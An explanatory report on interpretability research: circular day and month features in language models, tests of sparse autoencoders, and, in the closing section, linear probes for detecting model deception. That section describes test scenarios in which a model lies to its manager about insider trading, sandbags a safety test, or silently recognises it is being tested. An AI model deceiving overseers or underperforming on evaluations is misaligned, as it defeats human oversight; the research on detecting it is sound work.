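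Two dimensions are not enough to make something a genuinely two-dimensional feature, since any two unrelated features also span a plane. Engels and colleagues therefore defined when a feature is reducible, meaning that it is really a combination of simpler ones. A feature f gives each input on which it is active a list of numbers. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits those numbers into two parts, a and b, whose probability distribution p satisfies one of two conditions. The first is that the feature is separable:

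p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

Here a and b are independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the other. Latitude and longitude are an example. The second is that the feature is a mixture:

p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b)

δ(b) means that b is always zero in the first term, so a fraction w of the points lies in a space with fewer dimensions, such as a line. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction, because a poodle scores zero on "beagle". A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible.

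Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 are irreducible. If the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, so the two are not independent. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent, because a circle keeps the same shape when rotated. No straight line passes through more than two of the points.

Real activations are too messy to satisfy exact conditions, so the researchers measured how close a feature comes to each. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

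S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero when they are independent. The mixture index looks for the thin, straight band that contains the largest share of the points:

M(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

The direction v and the constant c set the position of the band, and ε, usually 0.1, sets its width relative to the spread of the data. If the seven days of the week are equally common and lie at the corners of a regular heptagon, the best band contains two corners, so the mixture index is 2/7, or about 0.29. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Neither index has a natural cut-off, and Engels and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting degree of reducibility may be subjective.

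### Finding the circles

Engels and his coauthors used sparse autoencoders to find candidate features without choosing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many directions spread around it, each covering a short arc. Neighbouring directions are nearly parallel. Two directions would be enough to rebuild every point on the circle, but the autoencoder would have to use both for almost every point, and training penalises that.

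The researchers therefore grouped directions that pointed in similar ways. For each group, they rebuilt the model's activations using only the directions in that group, then plotted the results two dimensions at a time. In GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 directions into 1,000 groups. Three groups produced circles, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, all in order. The two indices, combined into one score, ranked the day, month and year groups 9th, 28th and 15th. In Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the days and months again formed circles, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

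### Two days from Monday

A circle is a convenient shape for calendar arithmetic. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and place day d at the angle 2πd/7:

circle(d) = (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

The seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, so each is about 51.4 degrees from the next. Monday is at 0 degrees, and adding two days means rotating by about 102.9 degrees, to Wednesday. The small networks in Chughtai's first project used the same kind of rotation. In both cases, going past the end of the cycle needs no extra step.

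Engels and colleagues tested three models on sentences such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and seven durations gave 49 prompts, and a similar set for months had 144. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest logit among the days or months.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 (59%) | 143 of 144 (99%) |
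| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 (63%) | 125 of 144 (87%) |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 (16%) | 10 of 144 (7%) |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 can't do the task even though it has the circles. The two larger models can do it, but they fail when the same problem is written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

The researchers tested whether the larger models use their circles by changing a model's activations partway through a prompt. They first fitted a probe that located the circle in the activations for the starting day. Then they moved, for example, the point for Monday to where Friday belongs, and set everything else in that activation to its average over all the prompts to remove any other trace of Monday. If the model gets the day from the circle, it should now answer "two days from Monday" with "Sunday". They tried every possible replacement, for a total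 of 294 experiments on weekdays and 1,584 on months.

In the early layers of both models, moving the point shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, using the sparse autoencoder's circle also put the new answer's logit ahead of the old one's, by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the circle the researchers had fitted to the prompts. At layer 6, the autoencoder's circle gave a lead of 2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had no real effect. The autoencoder's circle was therefore more stable across the two layers than the fitted circle. When the researchers moved the point inside and outside Mistral's circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

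These experiments are good evidence that the models read the starting day or month from the circle, but much weaker evidence about how they do the addition. A model that converted the angle to an ordinary number before adding would respond the same way.

### Does the model rotate the circle?

*Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) summarises the finding as models solving these problems by rotating the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arithmetic in the Wild* on Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models Engels had used, and found that it instead adds the numbers as it would in a sum. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 to February.

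They showed this by copying activations between prompts at layer 18, where the model combines its two inputs. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the question about August into an unrelated sum made it answer "14", or sometimes "114". Copying from months to sums gave the expected number more than 60 percent of the time. Month questions whose sums were 3 and 15 produced "3" and "15" respectively, although both sums mean March. On a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 would be the same point, so the model can't be using such a circle at this stage.

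The addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent. The neurons do use circles, but these repeat at intervals such as every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark had described this pattern in 2025 in how models represent numbers. For a sum of 14, the circle of period 2 represents that it is even, and the circle of period 10 represents that it ends in 4.

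This also explains some of the model's mistakes. The model made most of its errors when the answer ran past the end of the cycle, but those cases would be no harder than any others for a model that rotated a circle. Even on month questions that the model got wrong, Feucht and colleagues could often recover the correct sum, so in those cases the model failed when converting the sum to a month.

The two studies' findings are compatible. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the starting day or month, where Engels and colleagues had intervened, and another for the answer from about layer 22 onwards. Engels and colleagues had also found a circle for the answer, late in Mistral. Llama-3.1-8B therefore has calendar circles at the start and end of the calculation and ordinary numbers in the middle. Whether Mistral works the same way is still unknown.

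### Is a circle one feature or several?

The definition of irreducibility is meant to explain why a circle counts as one two-dimensional feature and not as two ordinary features, a cosine and a sine. Two coordinates describe any point on the circle, but they are not independent, and no pair of axes is more natural than any other, so there is no reason to single out two features.

Part of the early dispute was about the word "linear". Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), admitted that his team's definition had mixed up the idea that features have a single dimension with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Linear behavior here means that a model combines features by adding them and makes one stronger by scaling it up. Olah thought the second idea much more important, and a circle in a flat plane is compatible with it. Engels and colleagues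 agreed, and explained that by "one-dimensionally linear" they meant only the first. Researchers still rely on the broader hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), worked out how many neurons a model needs to both store and read its features linearly.

A harder objection is that the circle might be seven separate features, one for each day, that happen to lie close together. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, replied that the order of the days is striking. Under the standard theory, models pack many features into a limited space at nearly right angles to one another, which does not explain why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

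Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) have since offered an explanation for the circles in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months appear near each other in text depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that a simple model trained on such word counts places the months on a closed loop, with coordinates that follow sines and cosines. They found the predicted loops in word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models and do no arithmetic. The loops remained when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year. A model can therefore have a circle without being able to calculate with it, which helps explain why GPT-2 has circles but does the arithmetic poorly.

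Olah had suggested testing for continuity. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a single circular feature over seven separate ones. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral and found that adding "very early on" before a day moved its representation towards the previous day, while "very late on" moved it towards the next.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) seemed to add further support in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. When they moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a curve through the days of the week, the model's answers shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, whereas moving the activations in a straight line made the answers jump between days that are not neighbours.

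Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested both results in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) and concluded that the days behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. If the circle were a continuous clock with each day's point at noon, midnight would be about 26 degrees away. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Moving the point halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day elsewhere.

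Gupta and colleagues also found that the smooth transitions depended on which layer the researchers changed. Wurgaft and colleagues had changed a layer close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activations around the circle at layer 2, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Sentences that expressed doubt between two days mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than filling the gaps between days.

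Engels, who commented on a draft of this work, had presented continuity as a finding of his own paper, although his definition of an irreducible feature doesn't require it. The new result removes much of the evidence that the weekday circle is a single feature in Olah's sense. The new tests used the names of days, so they don't explain why "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. Gupta and colleagues also cautioned that days are inherently seven distinct values, and that other concepts, such as colours, might behave differently.

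### How common such features are

The original search found very few circles. In a comment on Mendel's post, one of Engels's co-authors wrote that the team had looked at 500 groups of directions in GPT-2 and about 2,000 in Mistral. In Mistral, only the days and months were clearly interesting. Mendel's post had raised a possible streetlight effect, in which researchers find circles because earlier work has primed them to spot them. One commenter asked whether flat plots had also biased the search towards flat shapes. Another thought that circles suit modular addition so well that they would probably be found even if nobody was looking for them. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or had been missed by their method.

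Later discoveries suggest that the method missed some features. *Sky sphere representation in language models* reports that models place stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the night sky, and no two-dimensional plot could fully show that shape. A member of DeepMind's interpretability team, discussing his post *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), had already cited the weekday paper as evidence that not all features are one-dimensional. Sparse autoencoders can still help find curved structures, as they did for Engels, but Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026) explains that each autoencoder feature captures only part of the curve. A researcher who examines those features one at a time could miss the circle.

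## Engels's tests of sparse autoencoders

Engels had used sparse autoencoders to find the weekday circles, and his next two studies tested the method. In October 2024 he measured what the autoencoders leave out of a model's activations. In February 2025 he and Subhash Kantamneni, another MIT researcher, tested whether autoencoders help with a practical task and found that simpler methods did at least as well. DeepMind's interpretability team published similar results a month later and stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders.

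### The training objective

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation vector h into a long list of amounts, a, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

a = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The matrix W_enc measures how strongly each learned direction is present, and σ sets small or negative amounts to zero. The columns of W_dec are the directions themselves, and the b's are learned constants. Researchers call each entry of a, together with its direction, a latent. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

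L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(a)

The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction. S(a) penalises the use of many latents, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

In the classic version, S(a) is the sum of the amounts, so training favours reconstructions that are slightly too small. Suppose λ is 1 and the activations are (3, 4), as in the earlier example about French text. Five units of the direction (0.6, 0.8) rebuild them exactly, for a total loss of 0 + 5 = 5. With only 4.5 units, the reconstruction is (2.7, 3.6) and the squared error is 0.25, so the total loss is lower, at 4.75. Most of the autoencoders Engels tested were of a newer type, JumpReLU, which penalises the number of latents in use rather than their size. TopK autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the k largest amounts.

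Researchers wanted such a tool because single neurons are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts than neurons, so it has to spread the concepts across its neurons. An SAE can have far more latents than the model has neurons, and any one text involves only a few concepts, so the sparsity penalty might push each latent to represent just one concept.

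Bricken, Templeton and colleagues gave this hope its first strong support in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They split a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, many of which made sense to people. Anthropic later found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a much larger model and strengthened it, which made the chatbot mention the bridge in every answer. If the method captured all of a model's concepts this cleanly, researchers could see which ones were active when the model answered a question and look for deception among them. But nobody has a correct list of a language model's concepts to compare the features against, so it was hard to tell how complete or accurate they were.

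### What the autoencoders leave out

Earlier researchers had found that wider autoencoders, those with more latents, rebuild activations more accurately, but that the error seems to level off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this leftover error directly. For each token, the error is the vector

e = h − ĥ

They tested how much of the autoencoder's error, e, a linear function of the original activations, h, could predict, by finding the matrix B that makes Bh as close as possible to e. Suppose an autoencoder has learned only the direction (1, 0). It rebuilds (3, 4) as (3, 0) and (2, 5) as (2, 0), leaving errors of (0, 4) and (0, 5). The error is always the second activation, so a fixed matrix predicts it perfectly. Such predictable error suggests that the autoencoder has missed whole directions in the activations.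 A fixed matrix could not capture an error that depended on the product of the two activations, because that relationship is nonlinear.

The researchers used existing autoencoders for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors from ordinary text, fitted the matrices on 150,000 of them and tested the predictions on the rest. The linear prediction explained 15 to 72 percent of the variation in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder, and the researchers gave about half as the typical figure. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, with a linear probe on the activations explaining 70 to 95 percent of the variation in size. Large autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

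To see what might remain as autoencoders grow, Engels and colleagues added the linear prediction back to the reconstruction and measured the share of the original variation that was still missing:

nonlinear error = 1 − R²(h, ĥ + Bh)

R² is the share of the variation in h that ĥ + Bh accounts for. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, this nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders became wider, as long as the average number of active latents stayed the same. The linear part shrank, which suggests that it contains most of the concepts that a small autoencoder misses and a larger one finds. When the researchers extended the trends to still larger autoencoders, some linear error remained as well.

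New autoencoders trained on each part of the error left 59 percent of the variation unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54 percent in the linear part, and the latents from the nonlinear part were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. Replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction makes the model worse at predicting text, and restoring either part of the error improved its predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

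The researchers then tried to reduce the nonlinear error. A slower but better way of choosing the amounts cut the total unexplained variation by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the network predicted between 4 and 14 percent of the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues concluded that there was room to make autoencoders "better, not just bigger".

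The prediction about larger autoencoders is extrapolated mainly from the middle layers. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the autoencoders got wider, but the study had too few of them to measure the trend well. The study still showed a practical weakness in treating an autoencoder's latents as a complete list of concepts. An auditor who searched the latents for signs of deception and found none could not rule deception out, because the evidence might be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

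### A test on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs, though incomplete, can beat other methods on a practical task. The researchers chose probing as a task where SAEs might have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe learns from all of a model's activations at once, so with little or poor data it can easily pick up a misleading pattern. A probe that uses only a few meaningful latents might be less likely to. Kantamneni and Engels co-led the project in the MATS programme, with Nanda as the senior researcher. Engels devised the method of comparison and ran the SAE probes.

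They assembled 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as whether a person is a basketball player or a place is in Manhattan, to harder ones, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page or one statement logically follows from another. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations on the last token of each text at layer 20, where the ordinary probes worked best. They repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

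To build an SAE probe, they ran the activations through an autoencoder and found the latents whose average amounts differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They kept the top 16 or 128 and trained a logistic regression on them, which is the kind of linear probe described earlier. The autoencoders had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. The competing methods used the raw activations:

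- logistic regression
- logistic regression on a smaller number of combined activations (PCA regression)
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

With so many methods and settings, some SAE probe would probably beat the other methods on any given test set by luck. The researchers avoided this with what they called a "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest AUROC on a separate validation set and recorded only that method's test score. They did this once with just the ordinary methods and once with the SAE probes added. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation set and logistic regression scores 0.90, so the researchers pick the SAE probe. If it then scores 0.87 on the test set, where logistic regression would have scored 0.89, adding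 SAE probes to the quiver lowers the recorded score by 0.02.

With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This was unsurprising because the SAE's reconstruction loses information and an ordinary probe has enough data to do well. The researchers expected SAEs to do better in four harder conditions.

| Condition | How the researchers created it | Result |
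|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | "Yes" examples made up between 5 and 95 percent of the data | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Flipped up to half of the training labels | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Changed the language, names or difficulty of the test examples in 8 datasets | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

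In the first two conditions, the procedure chose SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets, so the lack of improvement did not come from leaving them out. In the last two, the validation data no longer resembled the test data and could not be used to choose a method fairly, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

The failure on shifted data was the most surprising, because a latent for a concept should respond to it in a new setting. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. They tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", described the English examples correctly but did not indicate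 this limit.

The researchers also considered whether the probes relied on irrelevant latents. They had another language model rank latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the low-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the drop caused by the shift in data. The main problem seemed to be that even relevant latents did not generalize to the new data.

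### How stronger baselines changed the conclusion

These results appeared to conflict with a 2024 Anthropic study in which SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. The Anthropic researchers had used each latent's highest activation across all tokens in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the ordinary last-token methods 19.6 percent of the time, up from 2.2 percent when both used only the last token.

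This apparent success for SAEs came from a comparison that had changed two things at once. The SAE probe now used the whole text, while its competitors still used only the last token. The Anthropic researchers had tried to make their own comparison fair by also taking the highest value of each raw activation. That works poorly, because a single raw activation usually has no clear meaning and its highest value isn't very informative.

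Kantamneni and colleagues built a better competitor, which learns where in the text to look:

score = Σₜ wₜ(v · hₜ), where wₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

Here hₜ is the activation vector at token t. The vector v measures the property in question, and q determines the weight of each token, with the weights adding up to 1. If three tokens have scores of 0, 4 and 0 and weights of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the text scores 3.6, even though the last token contributes nothing. Adding this probe to the ordinary methods lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7 percent, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAEs with a weak baseline.

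The same thing happened when the researchers used SAEs to check their data's quality. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same flaw without an autoencoder, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and checking which tokens it responded to most.

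In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, an SAE latent for bad grammar repeatedly conflicted with the official labels, and the latent was often right. Three language models, by majority vote, classified 25 percent of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences as wrong. An ordinary probe also identified many of the errors, but the SAE kept an advantage on the mislabeled sentences, where the single latent was considerably more accurate than the probe.

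In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they were repeatedly "initially tricked" by promising results, but each improvement disappeared when they found a stronger baseline. They had wanted SAEs to beat the baselines, and an earlier post on the project had been more positive. They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs reconstructed activations more accurately at a given sparsity, but made only slightly better probes, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reconstruction accuracy at a given sparsity, which researchers had been improving, was therefore a poor guide to usefulness.

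A commenter on the post objected that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse in this comparison, since a model's true concepts need not match the questions in the datasets. The researchers had acknowledged much the same limitation in the paper, where they called the study one carefully tested data point, not a general verdict on SAEs. Another objection was that they had used the same layer for every task, which hurts a probe restricted to a few latents more than one that can combine many weak signals. Someone replied in the comments that this favours ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made much difference.

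### DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team published its own test of sparse autoencoders, in a post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Neither Engels nor Chughtai was an author, although Rajamanoharan and Nanda had also worked on the sparse-probing paper. The team studied a single task closer to AI safety, detecting harmful user requests to a chatbot.

They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. The test set included new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. It also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to find synonyms for words in a dangerous instruction. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the test set.

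A probe using a single latent could not fit the training data well. A probe using about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the new ones. The researchers had expected SAE probes to be slightly worse on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the explanation was that the autoencoder discarded information that mattered mainly on the new data. When the team trained a linear probe on an autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its performance fell by 0.0018 on similar data and by 0.048 on the new data. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether better autoencoders would solve the problem, because harmful intent might be a mixture of many concepts that no small set of latents could capture, even in a perfect autoencoder.

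SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the best latents for separating the two kinds of prompt responded to question marks, because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this difference before the main test, which also made the ordinary probe more reliable. This made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, though the team thought it could probably have found the difference without them.

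Smith and colleagues decided to give lower priority to basic SAE research "for the moment", while keeping SAEs as one tool among others. They wrote that their probing results alone would not have justified this. They were also influenced by the sparse-probing study and by negative results on other tasks, including removing dangerous knowledge from a model and steering its behaviour. They also cited a test by Apollo Research, where Chughtai worked before DeepMind, in which ordinary probes detected deception better than SAE probes. The team thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but expected them to remain helpful for investigating unexplained behaviour.

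### Looking for unknown concepts

SAE supporters replied that these studies had tested the wrong use. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish acting on a concept that the researcher has already chosen from discovering one that the researcher could not have named in advance. Detecting harmful requests is an example of the first, and finding out what makes readers click on a headline is an example of the second.

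An SAE needs no labelled examples of the concept, so that person can use one to check which latents predict clicks and then read the texts that activate those latents. Researchers have used related methods to investigate which concepts a language model represents after it writes the first line of a poem. Peng and colleagues found that the negative results came from tasks where the concept was already known, while the positive results mostly came from tasks where the aim was to discover concepts.

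They argue that SAEs are inevitably at a disadvantage in detection, because a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activations it came from. This accounts well for the results with plentiful data. The argument is not conclusive when data are scarce or noisy, because a well-organised summary can then be easier to learn from than the full activations. Kantamneni and Engels had looked for this advantage and had not found it.

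The distinction fits their other results better. SAEs were most helpful for finding things the researchers had not been looking for, such as the punctuation clue. Ordinary probes could also reveal that clue, but with more work, and Kantamneni and Engels thought their method of using probes this way would miss a clue that was only the second or third most important. They considered finding such unexpected clues the best remaining case for SAEs.

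However, discovery is harder to test than detection, and the descriptions of latents can be wrong. In the sparse-probing study, a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher who relied on such labels could miss the concept they were looking for. For AI safety, SAEs are therefore better suited to suggesting possible problems with a model than to ruling them out.

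### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

DeepMind continued to release SAEs, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a set covering every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Neither Engels nor Chughtai appears to have contributed. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), has six authors and names neither man in its contributions or acknowledgements, though it cites Engels's work on circular features. The team wrote that it was interested in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour but "less excited" about designing new kinds. Its list of open problems includes finding the "dark matter" of truly nonlinear features.

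Later research has added to the doubts about what SAEs find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9 percent of those features.

The argument about baselines also continues in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey. It accepts that the sparse-probing study showed how much the choice of baseline matters, but cautions that baselines may not explain every disagreement with more positive studies, which used different data, classifiers and feature-selection methods. Researchers still use the 113 tasks to compare new autoencoders, as in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026).

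Some researchers question whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that people can understand most neurons directly. He and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire reported supporting experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). If they are right, the problem that SAEs were meant to solve was smaller than it seemed.

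Kantamneni moved to Anthropic and helped develop a different kind of autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from that description. The text replaces the sparse list of latents. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description can still be misleading, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

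Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done much to popularise SAEs, has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that over the past year the team had moved from trying to explain models completely in terms of interpretable components towards work that could help with safety within 18 months.

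## Chughtai's work on detecting deception from a model's activations

Chughtai helped run a test at Apollo Research in which ordinary linear probes detected deception better than sparse autoencoders did. DeepMind's interpretability team cited this test as one of several reasons for moving away from sparse autoencoders. In the resulting paper, published in February 2025, Chughtai and his colleagues reported that a simple probe could identify a model's deceptive responses almost perfectly. Nine months later, after moving to DeepMind, he and his co-authors argued in a second paper that nobody could yet tell how well such a probe works, because researchers had no examples of AI systems that they knew to be deceiving anyone on purpose. In 2026 other researchers found that the original probe does poorly on models trained to keep secrets. Some of them then built better probes but had to work around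 the same shortage of examples.

### The same words under two instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn used linear probes to look for signs of deception in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Honest and deceptive answers usually contain different words, so a probe can easily learn to detect the words instead of the deception. The researchers avoided this by keeping the model's words the same and changing only its instructions.

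*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the method. One instruction is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive". After each instruction, the researchers insert the same unfinished statement as the model's reply, such as "The blue whale is the". They leave off the ending so that the probe can't just learn to recognise false sentences. Since the unfinished statement is the same in both cases, any difference in its activations must come from the instruction. The researchers hoped that this difference would represent the model's intention to deceive.

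The probe is a logistic regression that predicts from a token's activations which instruction the model received. To judge a new response of T tokens, it scores every token and takes the average:

score = (1/T) Σₜ (w · hₜ + b)

The researchers tested the probe on situations quite unlike the training statements. In one, the model acts as a stock trader, receives an insider tip and trades on it against company policy. Its manager then asks whether it had inside information, and the model can admit it or lie. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety test, a behavior known as sandbagging. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes a third test, with 371 role-play scenarios. Each gives the model a character with a reason to lie and pairs an honest answer with a deceptive one.

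Across the tests, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The researchers set a threshold at which the probe would flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that the probe caught at least 96 percent of the deceptive responses at that threshold.

Cooney, Africa and Irving work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. When they repeated the experiment, they could reproduce the reported performance only by following the released code where it apparently differed from the published method. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies each response by its average token score. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive role-play responses that the probe detected fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

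Such a discrepancy could matter when responses differ in length, for example. Suppose 98 harmless responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and two more have 5 tokens each, all scoring 0.9. A threshold of 0.2 flags only 10 of the 9,810 tokens, or 0.1 percent, but it flags 2 of the 100 responses. To keep false alarms to 1 percent of responses, the researchers would need a higher threshold, which would miss more deception. The correction doesn't change the AUROCs, because they don't depend on a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable, and that small changes such as using a different layer could greatly alter how much deception the probe caught.

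The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses. Natarajan and colleagues report that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly be distinguishing factual writing from creative writing. Averaging across tokens causes errors too, because a lie that takes up 5 tokens of a 100-token response has little effect on the response's score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered probes promising for monitoring, but thought theirs did not yet work well enough to be a robust defence.

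### Ten thousand false alarms

As in the earlier example of harmful conversations, even a detector that performed as well as originally reported would raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where deception is presumably rare. If 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive, a detector that catches 95 percent of them at a false positive rate of 1 percent raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones per million responses. Checking them all would take about 840 hours at five minutes per alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

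The same detector would be much more useful in a safety test designed to provoke deception. If 100 of 1,000 responses were deceptive, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag only 9. In either setting, developers would need to know that the 95 percent detection rate holds for the kind of deception they are worried about.

### Why a detector needs examples of known deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lacked the examples needed to evaluate such a detector. Smith proposed the project and ran the final experiments. Chughtai contributed to the main ideas, ran experiments that shaped the project and co-wrote the paper. Engels and others commented on the manuscript.

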